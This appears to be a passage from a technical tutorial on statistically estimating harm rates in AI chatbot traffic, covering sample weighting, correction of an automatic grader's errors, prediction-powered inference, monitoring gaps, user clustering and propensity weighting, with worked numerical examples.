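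If people check the grader's labels on the monitored sample, they will find about 110 false flags among 42,888 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.26%. Correcting the harm rate with this unweighted figure gives −0.10%. Weighting each checked conversation by 40, 20 or 4 gives a false-positive rate of 0.10% and the correct harm rate.

Dobi and colleagues derive the general result for Pinterest, where errors may be more common on risky or widely viewed items. Since Pinterest measures the share of views, the relevant error rates are averages weighted by views, which a convenience validation set would misstate. Pinterest has people label a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same design as the main measurement, and reweights their labels the same way. A set of difficult test cases is useful for comparing prompts, but its false-positive rate should not go into the correction.

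Even correctly weighted error rates apply only to the traffic they were averaged over. In the example, the grader's rate for coding would be 0.068%. Correcting that with the overall false-positive rate of 0.10% would give a negative harm rate for coding, although the same correction works for the traffic as a whole. A developer who wants corrected rates by topic needs error rates by topic.

The people who validate the grader also make mistakes. Dobi and colleagues compared reviewers with policy experts in two policy areas. The majority vote of three reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points higher than a single reviewer on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Pinterest therefore checks a new grader against majority votes before using it. Any correction based on human labels estimates the harm rate the labelers would have reported.

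### When Pinterest applies the correction

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and monitors the grader's error rates, because the correction adds variance. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the measured bias approaches the smallest change in prevalence the team wants to detect. In the running example, the false-positive rate is 61% of the apparent rate, well above the first threshold, so the correction should be applied. With 90% sensitivity, the false-positive rate would reach that threshold at about 0.007%, or one false flag per 14,000 harmless conversations. At that point, the 70 false flags in the traffic would happen to offset the 70 missed cases.

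Because errors in grading rare violations mostly push the measured rate up, Pinterest treats an unusual rise as suspect. Its team grades the same sampled items again and asks experts to check the positives that influence the estimate most. If the experts confirm that the grader is biased, the team updates the error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days. Experts usually find that the false positives are borderline content, so an inflated rate can still reflect a worse experience for users. Pinterest still counts these items as errors because they do not violate the written policy.

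### The difference estimator

A developer can correct an automatic grader without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. The grader labels all the traffic, and people label a random subset with known sampling rates. Let *g* be the grader's label, *y* the human label, which we take as correct, and *π* the probability that people label a given conversation. The *difference estimator* is

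estimated number of harmful conversations = sum of *g* over the traffic + sum of (*y* − *g*)/*π* over the human-labelled conversations.

Dividing the corrected total by the number of conversations gives the grader's apparent rate plus a weighted mean of its errors. If the grader from the first example labels all the traffic, it flags 1,629 conversations. People then label the 43,000 conversations in the monitored sample. On average, the false flags they find represent 999 in the traffic, and the missed cases they find represent 70. The corrected total is 1,629 − 999 + 70 = 700.

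The estimator is unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

1. The sum of *g* over the traffic is the same whichever conversations people label.
2. Weighting by 1/*π* makes the second sum average the total of *y* − *g* over the traffic.
3. Adding the two cancels the *g* terms and leaves the total of *y*, the number of harmful conversations.

The estimator is unbiased even if the grader is inaccurate, for example if it flags conversations at random or flags only harmless ones. But the grader's labels must not depend on which conversations people labeled. If the developer tunes the grading prompt on the same human labels later used to correct the grader's errors, the grader will seem more accurate than it is and the correction will be too small.

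### How good must the grader be?

A poor grader cannot bias the difference estimator, but it can make it less precise. If the software selects conversations for human labelling independently, the variance of the estimated total is the sum of (1/*π* − 1)(*y* − *g*)² over the traffic, where *π* is a conversation's probability of selection, *y* its human label and *g* its grader score. Only the grader's errors add to this variance, so a grader improves precision if they add less than the harmful conversations would with no grader (*g* = 0).

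The first grader is right about 99.9% of conversations, but using it raises the standard error from 96 harmful conversations, with human labels alone, to 177. It makes 1,069 errors, which is more than the number of harmful conversations (700), and most of the errors are in coding, where each human-labelled conversation has a weight of 40. With the stricter grader, the standard error is 76, even though that grader misses more harm.

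The developer can avoid the loss of precision by relying less on a poor grader, replacing *g* in both sums with *λg*, where *λ* is between 0 and 1. The proof still works for any *λ* chosen without the current human labels, for example from last month's data. At *λ* = 0 the method ignores the grader, and at *λ* = 1 it is the ordinary difference estimator. The best *λ* for the first grader is about 0.22, which reduces the standard error to 87.

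Choosing *λ* separately for each topic reduces it further, to 82. The best value for a topic is close to the share of the grader's flags that are right, which is 15% for coding, 31% for everyday questions and 90% for personal advice. So a coding flag counts as about 0.15 of a harmful conversation until people check it.

The developer can gain far more by having people read every conversation the grader flags. The first grader flags 1,629 conversations in the month, so this adds only about 1,500 reviews to the existing sample. False flags then no longer affect the estimate. Only the 70 cases the grader missed still have to be estimated from the random sample, and the standard error falls to about 30. However, in about three months out of four, reviewers would find none of the 12 missed coding cases, and the calculated interval would be too narrow.

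### Prediction-powered inference

The difference estimator has become popular in machine learning as *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies its use with automatic graders. People label a uniformly random subset of conversations, and the estimate is the grader's apparent rate on the other conversations minus the average amount by which its labels exceed the human labels on that subset. The PPI++ version scales the grader's labels by *λ*.

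Chen and colleagues relate these methods by how each predicts the true label from the grader's label. The best estimator would replace each grader label with the average true label among conversations that received it. PPI uses the grader's label unchanged, and PPI++ multiplies it by *λ*. For yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best *λ* has the lowest possible variance in large samples. For other kinds of labels, such as severity scores, a more flexible model of how true labels relate to grader labels may do better.

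Chen and colleagues' results assume that every conversation is equally likely to receive a human label. If developers sample topics at different rates, they can apply PPI within each topic and average the results, weighting each topic by its share of traffic. This stratified form is the difference estimator with one sampling rate per topic. Doubly robust estimation combines predictions and weighted errors in the same way, for cases in which the sampling rates are uncertain.

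The table compares the methods when the grader labels all the traffic and people label the usual 43,000 conversations. The Rogan-Gladen column uses weighted error rates estimated from those human labels. With human labels alone, the standard error is 96.

| Grader | Rogan-Gladen | Difference estimator | One *λ* for all topics | Separate *λ* for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 196 | 177 | 87 | 82 |
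| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 101 | 76 | 70 | 69 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 38 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Chen and colleagues prove that with uniform labelling, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. PPI also has the smaller variance in the example, where sampling rates are unequal. Rogan-Gladen does worse because it divides by *s* − *f*, which increases the random error. With the first two graders, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than using the human labels alone.

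### Is there still a case for Rogan-Gladen?

Rogan-Gladen can use old human labels, whereas the difference estimator needs new ones for each period. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defends Rogan-Gladen on the ground that its assumptions remain valid when the calibration data differ from the data under test. Suppose harm in the running example doubles to 0.140% next month while the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Rogan-Gladen with last month's error rates gives the correct 0.140%. The difference estimator with last month's average error gives 0.133%, because the grader now misses more cases.

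The argument depends on the grader's error rates staying constant. Sadinle and colleagues make the same assumption when they audit Amazon's classifier at the start of a measurement cycle and use its error rates for the rest of the cycle. They note that the assumption holds if defective products keep showing the same signs of defects and sound products keep looking the same. Their simple formula also assumes the error rates don't depend on how much attention a product receives.

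A grader's error rates are especially likely to change when the developer releases a new model, because the grader then judges different text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested graders on answers to biology questions. For the grader Mistral Large, Youden's *J* (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, or *s* − *f*) was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Using one set of error rates for both models could give a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

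Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a corrected comparison. These checks are too weak for rare harms. The first grader in the running example has a high *J* of 0.90. If its false-positive rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% on a new model's answers, *J* would change by only 0.0002, but correcting with the old error rates would give a harm rate of 0.092% instead of 0.070%. The developer would think the new model was about 30% more harmful, although only the grader's false-positive rate had changed.

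Errors that depend on the content are even harder to correct. Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that Claude Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments without a second-person word such as "you", but 51% of those with four or more. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so Claude Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. Correcting for the overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points. This finding is about a trend, not an overall rate, and the bias did not appear in the same way in the chatbot dialogues they tested. But a developer could make the same mistake when comparing topics or months in which the grader's error rates differ.

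Yue and Vance propose a form of the difference estimator that uses the grader's scores to decide which comments people should label. It samples comments more often if they matter more to the result and their labels are harder to predict. Because the sampling rates are known, its estimates of trends stay unbiased even if the grader's scores are chosen, with knowledge of the correct labels, to mislead the audit. In simulated audits, the method's 95% intervals were reliable with at least 250 human labels. In some cases, the intervals from PPI++ with uniform sampling contained the true value in as few as 55% of audits.

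The difference estimator is therefore the better choice for a published harm rate when people can label a new random sample each period. Rogan-Gladen is useful for estimates between those samples if the model and the grader have not changed.

### Pinterest's calibration for experiments

Pinterest faces a different problem when it tests product changes on groups of users. Grading a separate sample for every group every day would take about a billion labels a year for each content category. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that covers about 250 experimental groups a day without extra labelling. It works in three steps.

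1. The system sorts content by the score of an existing machine-learning model into buckets, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
2. It estimates the share of views in each bucket that belong to the category, using the weighted sample that Pinterest's language model already labels every day.
3. For each group, it multiplies each bucket's rate by the share of the group's views in that bucket and adds the results.

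Suppose a developer used this method in the running example with two buckets. The high-score bucket contains 20,000 conversations, 500 of them harmful (2.5%), and the low-score bucket contains the other 980,000, 200 of them harmful (about 0.02%). If only 1% of an experimental group's conversations fall in the high-score bucket, instead of 2%, the method estimates a harm rate of 0.045% for that group.

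This assumes a given score means the same probability of harm in every group. Xu and colleagues found that this worked well for many comparisons between countries and between parts of the app, but it can fail between kinds of content. For example, the same score might correspond to different rates of AI-generated images in art and in home decor. They suggest testing whether bucket rates differ between groups, and partly adjusting each group's rates when there are enough labels.

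The assumption is riskier for experiments with AI models. Pinterest's filtering changes which items people see but not the items themselves, whereas a new chatbot model changes the content of the conversations. If the new model halved harm within the high-score bucket without changing the scores, the method would show no improvement.

Xu and colleagues compared the system's estimates with direct measurements by the language model in about 300 audits. The system's 95% interval contained the direct estimate in 92% of them, which is reasonable because the direct estimates are uncertain too. In one filtering experiment, however, direct measurement gave reductions of 0.70 and 0.31 percentage points in two categories, while the system gave 1.03 and 0.49. Both methods showed that filtering worked, but the system's estimates of the effect were about one and a half times as large.

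In another experiment, a single direct measurement found a small reduction that was not statistically significant, while the system found a reduction of about 4% by checking whether the daily differences were consistently in the same direction. But the system used the same bucket rates every day, so the consistency shows only that people saw fewer high-scoring items. The conclusion that the category itself became about 4% less common depends on the bucket rates being right for both groups.

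The audits also cannot detect errors that the system shares with the language model, because Xu and colleagues treat the language model's labels as the truth. If the language model flags harmless items, it raises both the bucket rates and the direct estimates, so the two can agree even though both are too high. A developer who adopted this method would still need human labels from a weighted sample to correct the bucket rates.

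## How should uneven coverage of times and users be corrected?

Developers also review some days and users far more than others. Days can serve as strata, just as topics can. Suppose a model has 100,000 conversations a day for 28 days. The harm rate is 0.05% on ordinary days but 0.15% on two days when a faulty update is live. The developer normally reviews 1% of conversations but reviews 10% on those two days.

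| Days | Conversations | Harmful | Reviewed | Harmful among reviewed | Weight | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 ordinary days | 2,600,000 | 1,300 | 26,000 | 13 | 100 | 1,300 |
| 2 incident days | 200,000 | 300 | 20,000 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| All | 2,800,000 | 1,600 | 46,000 | 43 | | 1,600 |

The plain average is 43 / 46,000, or 0.093%. The weighted estimate is 1,600 / 2,800,000, or 0.057%, which is correct.

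The 18,000 extra reviews lower the standard error of the monthly figure only slightly, from about 398 harmful conversations to 362. Spreading them evenly over the month would have lowered it to about 310. The extra reviews are much more useful for measuring the incident, where they cut the standard error from 172 to 52.

A developer who has lost the daily sampling rates can estimate them from daily traffic counts, under the same assumption as for topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew its messages from a table that was itself a sample, taken at a rate that varied over time. The study adjusted the weights to keep a fixed ratio between the sample and total messages sent.

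### Gaps in monitoring

If monitoring fails on the two incident days, the reviewers find 13 harmful conversations on the other 26 days, and weighting gives 1,300 / 2,600,000, or 0.05%. This rate is correct for those 26 days but too low for the month.

Interpolation fills a gap with the average of the days on either side, or of the same weekdays in neighbouring weeks. Here it also gives 0.05%, because every neighbouring day has that rate. It assumes that the missing days were like their neighbours, so that whatever stopped the monitoring was unrelated to harm. That is plausible for planned maintenance or a reviewers' holiday, but much less so if a surge in traffic overloaded both the logging system and a safety filter, or if the reviewers stopped their routine work to deal with an incident.

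Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how brief a peak can be. From August 5, a fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which degraded the answers. A routine load balancing change on August 29 increased the number of misrouted requests, and the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. If the company had lost its data for the days between the change and the fix, interpolating between the data before and after the gap would have missed the peak.

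If the conversations from the gap still exist, the developer can sample them later. Sampling a random 1% of the two missing days would take 2,000 reviews and find about three harmful cases. Each would have a weight of 100, so the estimate would recover the 300 missing harmful cases on average. If the conversations are gone, the developer can report 0.05% for the 26 monitored days and calculate how much the gap could change the monthly rate. Even a harm rate of 0.5% on the missing days, ten times the usual rate, would raise the monthly rate only to 0.082%.

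### How large a change can weekly figures detect?

Daily estimates of a rare harm are very noisy. With 1,000 reviews on an ordinary day, reviewers find no harmful conversations about 61% of the time, and a single case puts the day's estimate at 0.1%, twice the true rate.

Pinterest smooths its daily estimates with a seven-day average. According to Dobi and colleagues, a comparison of two separate weeks has an 80% chance of detecting a change about 0.76 times as large as the half-width of the daily 95% interval. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the smallest change Pinterest can typically detect this reliably is 5.0% to 6.5% of the usual rate. With 1,000 reviews a day, the smallest rise the developer in the example could detect is from 0.05% to about 0.16%. The two-day incident raises that week's true average only to 0.079%, so routine monitoring would probably miss it.

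The rule assumes that each day's error is independent of the next. If a news story changes what people ask about for several days, those days' estimates tend to be high or low together. Let *ρ*₁ be the correlation between estimates one day apart, *ρ*₂ the correlation two days apart, and so on. The variance of the weekly average is then larger by a factor of

1 + 2 × [(6/7)*ρ*₁ + (5/7)*ρ*₂ + … + (1/7)*ρ*₆].

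If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive days and halves with each further day of separation, the factor is 2.4 and the standard error is 56% larger. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat their rule as a best case and check it against past data. They report that in many policy areas, changes in the mix of topics and inconsistent labelling cause more day-to-day variation than sampling error does, and more labels do not fix either problem.

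### Did the model change, or its users?

A correctly estimated harm rate can rise from one month to the next even though the model has become safer. In the deployment with three topics, this could happen if personal advice doubled its share of traffic while an update made the model's advice less harmful.

| Topic | Share, month 1 | Share, month 2 | Harm rate, month 1 | Harm rate, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
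| Coding | 60% | 50% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Everyday questions | 36% | 42% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Personal advice | 4% | 8% | 1.00% | 0.80% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.070% | 0.095% |

*Standardisation* applies each month's harm rates to the same fixed mix of traffic. With the first month's mix, the second month's rate is

0.60 × 0.02% + 0.36 × 0.05% + 0.04 × 0.80% = 0.062%.

The total rise of 0.025 percentage points therefore consists of a fall of 0.008 from the safer model and a rise of 0.033 from the new mix. This split depends on which month's mix is used as the standard. With the second month's mix, the first month's rate would have been 0.111%, so the update would have lowered harm by an estimated 14% instead of 11%. A developer who publishes a standardised series should use the same mix throughout and also publish the ordinary rate, since harm actually occurred at a rate of 0.095% in the second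 month.

The mix can include types of user as well as topics. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how long the coding agent Claude Code works before stopping. The 99.9th percentile of these durations rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the fall: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. It says its user base is changing because it is growing rapidly, and that it can measure only the net result of such changes.

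A growing user base can change the average even if nobody changes their behaviour. In the same study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. If each group accounted for half of all sessions, the overall figure would be about 30%. If new users raised the beginners' share to three quarters, it would fall to about 25%. Standardising by experience would remove this fall.

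But standardising by type of user is not always enough. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, mainly because existing groups of users changed what they used it for. Holding the mix of old and new users constant would leave most of that shift in place, so the developer would have to hold the mix of topics constant too.

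Standardisation can also exclude harm that the model helped cause. If a warmer-sounding model encourages people to ask for more personal advice, the standardised rate leaves out the harm that results from that shift. Standardisation also can't compare harm rates for a kind of use that did not exist in the earlier period, such as conversations that rely on a new tool. And if people start asking riskier questions within a topic, standardising by topic will attribute the extra harm to the model.

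### Variation while the same model is deployed

Comparing the month before a release with the month after it can mislead even when the mix stays the same. In a study mainly about predicting misbehaviour by replaying old conversations with a new model, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also compared weekly misbehaviour rates across three GPT-5-series deployments. They dropped weeks with less than half the median sample size and left out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its deployment. They measured each change as the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller. The median change within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile the changes between deployments were larger.

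The weekly figures reflect more than changing traffic. Williams and colleagues warn that updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and other adjustments during a deployment also affect the comparison. Chance probably contributes too. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5 had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. Misbehaviour involving self-harm occurred in 5.6 per 100,000 responses, so a typical week's sample would contain about one case or none. For rare categories like this, the weekly rate could double or fall to zero by chance alone.

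The same named model can also behave differently after a product change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints in spring 2026 to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, a lower default setting for how much the model reasons before answering.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
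- From April 16 to April 20, a system-prompt instruction to write less.

Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Comparing model versions would have missed the first two changes and could not have separated the third from the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same day. A developer can reduce this problem by starting a new time stratum at every product change and separating the affected users from the rest. The API was unaffected and could have served as a comparison.

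### From conversations to people

A random sample of conversations is not a random sample of users. Suppose the million conversations in the running example come from 200,000 people, distributed as follows.

| Users | People | Conversations each | All conversations | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 180,000 | 2 | 360,000 | 360 | 0.100% |
| Heavy | 20,000 | 32 | 640,000 | 340 | 0.053% |
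| All | 200,000 | 5 on average | 1,000,000 | 700 | 0.070% |

A random 1% of conversations contains 6,400 from heavy users and 3,600 from light users. Heavy users produce 64% of the sampled conversations but are only 10% of users. The sample is suitable for estimating the harm rate per conversation, but it gives heavy users too much weight in an estimate for the average user.

Let *k* be the number of conversations a user had in the period. Two rules convert between the units:

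- To average over people from a sample of conversations, multiply each conversation's usual weight by 1/*k*.
- To average over conversations from a sample of people, give each reviewed conversation the weight *k*/*m* divided by the user's sampling rate, where *m* is the number of that user's conversations reviewed.

Under the first rule, the 6,400 heavy-user conversations count as 6,400/32 = 200 and the 3,600 light-user conversations as 3,600/2 = 1,800, which restores the 10% share of heavy users. The weighted harm rate, which is the share of harmful conversations in the average user's month, becomes 0.095%. It is above 0.070% because light users have the higher harm rate.

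For the second rule, suppose the developer draws 1% of users and reviews two conversations from each. A light user's conversation then has a weight of 100 and a heavy user's 1,600. On average, the reviewers would find 3.6 harmful conversations among light users and 0.2125 among heavy users, for a weighted total of 360 + 340 = 700.

Medical researchers use similar conversions. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* explains that BEACH, a survey of Australian general practice, samples doctor visits rather than patients. Someone who returns during the survey can appear twice, so the survey's rates are not rates of illness among patients. *The prevalence of diagnosed chronic conditions and multimorbidity in Australia* uses the number of visits each patient made in the previous year to estimate how common chronic conditions are in the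 population. If that number is missing, the researchers substitute the average for patients of the same sex and age group with the same number of chronic conditions.

AI developers may not know *k*. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic sampled individual actions by agents on its API, and it notes that this over-represents deployments that take many actions to reach a goal. It can't reliably link API requests into sessions, so it can't weight the actions by session length. Even in a chat product, *k* counts conversations per account, and one person may have several accounts.

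### How many users ever encounter harm?

As noted at the start, the share of users who encounter harm depends on how concentrated it is. In this example, the 700 harmful conversations could be distributed in either of these ways:

- If they occur independently, about 697 people encounter harm, or 0.35% of users.
- If 180 light users have two each and 34 heavy users have ten each, only 214 people do, or 0.11%.

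In both cases, the harm rate per conversation is 0.070% and the average user's rate is 0.095%. A sample with one conversation from each selected user would look the same in both, whatever the weights, because it never includes two harmful conversations from the same person.

Reviewing several conversations per user helps but still misses some affected users. Chatterji and colleagues used one sample with up to six messages per user. If reviewers read six of a heavy user's 32 conversations, they have a 19% chance of finding harm if one of the 32 is harmful, and a 92% chance if ten are. The estimated share of sampled users with a harmful conversation would therefore be too low, by an amount that depends on how concentrated the harm is.

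Reading every conversation from a random sample of users avoids this problem. Sampling 1% of users would give 2,000 people and about 10,000 conversations. The sample would include about seven affected users in the first case and two in the second. Dobi and colleagues suggest a two-stage design for Pinterest that samples users and then some of each user's views, but they leave the details to future work.

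An automatic grader could read far more conversations, but the more conversations a user has, the more likely it is to wrongly flag at least one. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations would do this to about 3% of heavy users and about 0.5% of all users. The figure for all users is higher than the 0.35% who encounter harm in the first case.

The fault described in Anthropic's postmortem shows how far per-request and per-user rates can differ. Even in the worst hour, it affected only 16% of requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If errors had been independent and stayed at the initial rate of 0.8%, each user would have had to make about 45 requests for 30% of users to be affected. The errors were not independent because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once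 a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's follow-ups were likely to go there too.

### The design effect

Reviewers usually learn less from ten conversations with one user than from ten conversations with different users. Suppose the developer draws users at random and reviews *m* conversations from each, for a total of *n*. Let *S*² be the variance of a single label, and *ρ* the correlation between the labels of two conversations from the same user.

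1. The variance of one user's total is *mS*² from the single labels plus *m*(*m* − 1)*ρS*² from the pairs, since each label is correlated with *m* − 1 others.
2. There are *n*/*m* users. If users are independent of each other, their variances add up to *nS*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].
3. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, (*S*²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

A random sample of *n* independent conversations has variance *S*²/*n*, so clustering multiplies the variance by

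design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

For a rare harm, *ρ* is close to the chance that a user's conversation is harmful, given that another of their conversations was. If that chance is 5%, *ρ* is about 0.05, even though the overall harm rate is 0.07%. The table shows the effect on 10,000 reviews.

| Conversations per user | Design effect, *ρ* = 0.05 | Effective sample size | Design effect, *ρ* = 0.30 | Effective sample size |
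|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 9,520 | 1.3 | 7,690 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 6,900 | 3.7 | 2,700 |
| 30 | 2.45 | 4,080 | 9.7 | 1,030 |

If the number of conversations varies between users, *m* should be the sum of the squared conversation counts divided by the sum of the counts, which gives heavy users more influence. In the example above, when reviewers read everything from each sampled user, *m* is 21.2, compared with a simple average of 5. With *ρ* = 0.05, this makes the design effect about 2.0 instead of 1.2.

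If the software draws each conversation separately from the month's traffic, the design effect does not apply, and the stratified standard errors given earlier are still right for that month's harm rate, however concentrated the harm is among users. But clustering matters if the developer uses that month's rate to judge the model, because one person with a hundred harmful conversations can raise the month's true rate even though the model has not changed, and that person may be gone the next month.

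### Resampling by user

Developers can allow for clustering without estimating *ρ* by applying the bootstrap to whole users:

1. Group the reviewed conversations by user, keeping each conversation's weight.
2. Draw users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample. Each drawn user brings all of their reviewed conversations, and someone drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recalculate the weighted harm rate.
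4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Suppose reviewers read ten conversations from each of 1,000 users and find 20 harmful ones, all from two users. The harm rate is 0.20%. Resampling single conversations gives a standard error of about 0.045 percentage points, because it treats the 20 cases as unrelated. Resampling users gives 0.14 points, about three times as much. In about 14% of the user resamples, neither of the two users appears and the estimated harm rate is zero.

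The bootstrap can only reuse the users in the sample, so if the sample includes nobody with many harmful conversations, the interval will be too narrow. Resampling by user also assumes that users are independent, which is false when a fault affects many of them in the same hours. To compare a model's harm rate across periods, the developer can instead resample whole days, or blocks of several days if neighbouring days are correlated.

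## What can be done when the sampling rates are unknown?

Developers often have no record of how conversations were chosen for review. Reviewers may have picked from several queues over many months, or the software that set the rates may be gone. The developer then has to estimate the weights. Unlike most pollsters, the developer has a log of all the traffic, and comparing the monitored sample with it shows which kinds of conversation reviewers picked more often.

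A developer can still make many of the corrections below if it saves counts of conversations by topic, day and language before deleting the text. Anthropic, for example, keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used feedback data to study trends.

### Post-stratification

*Post-stratification* sorts the reviewed conversations into groups after sampling. Each reviewed conversation gets a weight equal to its group's size in the log divided by the number of reviews in that group. If the log in the running example records all three topics, the weights are again 40, 20 and 4, and the estimate is 700 harmful conversations.

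Suppose instead that the log only separates coding from everything else. The other 400,000 conversations have 28,000 reviews, so each review gets a weight of 14.3. The estimate is

3 × 40 + 109 × 14.3 = 120 + 1,557 = 1,677,

or 0.168%. That removes only about half of the plain average's bias. Everyday questions should have a weight of 20 and personal advice a weight of 4, and giving both 14.3 counts each harmful advice conversation more than three times too often.

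A developer whose log lacks topic labels can add them with a language model. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues) describes a system at Anthropic that extracts features such as topic, language and number of turns without people reading the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost about $490 at that rate. The system recovered the topic categories of almost 20,000 synthetic chats with 94% accuracy.

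Even a few wrong topic labels can distort the estimate when one topic is much riskier than the rest. Suppose the labelling model puts a tenth of personal advice under everyday questions, while reviewers had chosen conversations by their true topic. The group labelled "everyday" then has 364,000 conversations, 19,000 reviews and 19 harmful cases, which gives an estimate of 364 harmful conversations when the group contains 220. The estimated total rises from 700 to 844. The error would disappear if the sampling software had used the same faulty labels, because the sampling rate would then be the same throughout each labelled group.

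### Raking

Post-stratifying on two features requires knowing the size of every combination, such as personal advice from new users. If the developer knows only the totals for each feature, perhaps because topic counts and account data are stored in separate systems, it can use *raking*. Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeats until they match both. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes raking as the standard weighting method at Pew Research Center and many other pollsters.

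Suppose reviewers had favoured both personal advice and new users. The table shows the number of reviews in each combination, with the log's totals at the edges.

| | New users | Returning users | Total in log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 8,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Other topics | 7,200 | 15,600 | 960,000 |
| Total in log | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |

1. Multiply the personal-advice row by 40,000/12,000 and the other row by 960,000/22,800. The topic totals are now right, but the table has about 330,000 conversations from new users instead of 200,000.
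2. Multiply each column by whatever makes the user totals right. The estimate for personal advice from new users becomes 16,170, but the topic totals are now slightly off.
3. Repeat both steps. After the second round, the estimate is 19,911, and it settles at 20,000.

The final weights for personal advice are 2.5 for new users and 5 for returning users. For other topics, they are 25 and 50. These weights are correct if new users were twice as likely as returning users to be reviewed in both topic groups. Raking assumes this kind of pattern, where the sampling rate is a topic factor multiplied by a user factor.

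The assumption would fail if reviewers had paid extra attention to one combination. For example, if they had read 16,000 of the 20,000 advice conversations from new users, raking would estimate about 26,300 such conversations. If 1.6% of these were harmful, compared with 0.4% of the advice conversations with returning users, the estimated total of harmful conversations would be 775 instead of 700.

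### A model of the sampling rate

With many features, even a large sample has few reviews for most combinations of their values. For example, three topics, ten languages, five length bands and 24 hours of the day make 3,600 groups, with an average of 12 reviews each. A regression model can instead estimate the sampling rate from all of these features with a few dozen coefficients.

1. List every conversation in the log, with *R* = 1 if someone reviewed it and *R* = 0 otherwise.
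2. Fit a logistic regression of *R* on the recorded features *x*, which has the form log(*π*/(1 − *π*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …
3. Use the fitted model to calculate a sampling rate for each reviewed conversation. Statisticians call this rate the *propensity score*.
4. Weight each reviewed conversation by one divided by its fitted rate, and divide the weighted number of harmful conversations by the sum of the weights.

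If topic is the only feature, the fitted rates are 1/40, 1/20 and 1/4, and the result is the same as post-stratification. If the features include the risk score used to choose which conversations went to reviewers, the model can closely approximate the sampling rule.

The method is sensitive to errors in the fitted rates where rates are low. A conversation with a true rate of 1/40 and a fitted rate of 1/400 gets ten times the weight it should. A common remedy, discussed in Kang and Schafer's *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007), is to sort the cases by fitted rate, divide them into five equal groups and post-stratify on those groups. When the sampling model is right, this tends to remove more than 90% of the selection bias.

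However, five equal groups would work badly in the running example. The group with the highest sampling rates would contain all 40,000 advice conversations and 160,000 everyday questions, and the estimate would be about 1,376. When harm is concentrated in a small part of the traffic, the developer should give that part its own group.

### Density ratios

The developer can also train a classifier to tell the monitored sample from the log, and use its output to estimate the *density ratio*. For any set of features, this ratio is their share of the traffic divided by their share of the monitored sample. Coding makes up 60% of the traffic and 34.9% of the sample, so its ratio is 1.72. The ratio is 0.86 for everyday questions and 0.172 for personal advice. Multiplying each ratio by 1,000,000/43,000 gives the earlier weights of 40, 20 and 4.

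A classifier estimates this ratio without groups. The developer combines the reviewed conversations with a random draw from the log and trains the classifier to predict which set each conversation came from. Each reviewed conversation's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the log divided by the predicted probability that it came from the reviewed set. At Pew, Mercer and colleagues calculated propensity weights this way using random forests, which combine many decision trees and can detect interactions between features automatically.

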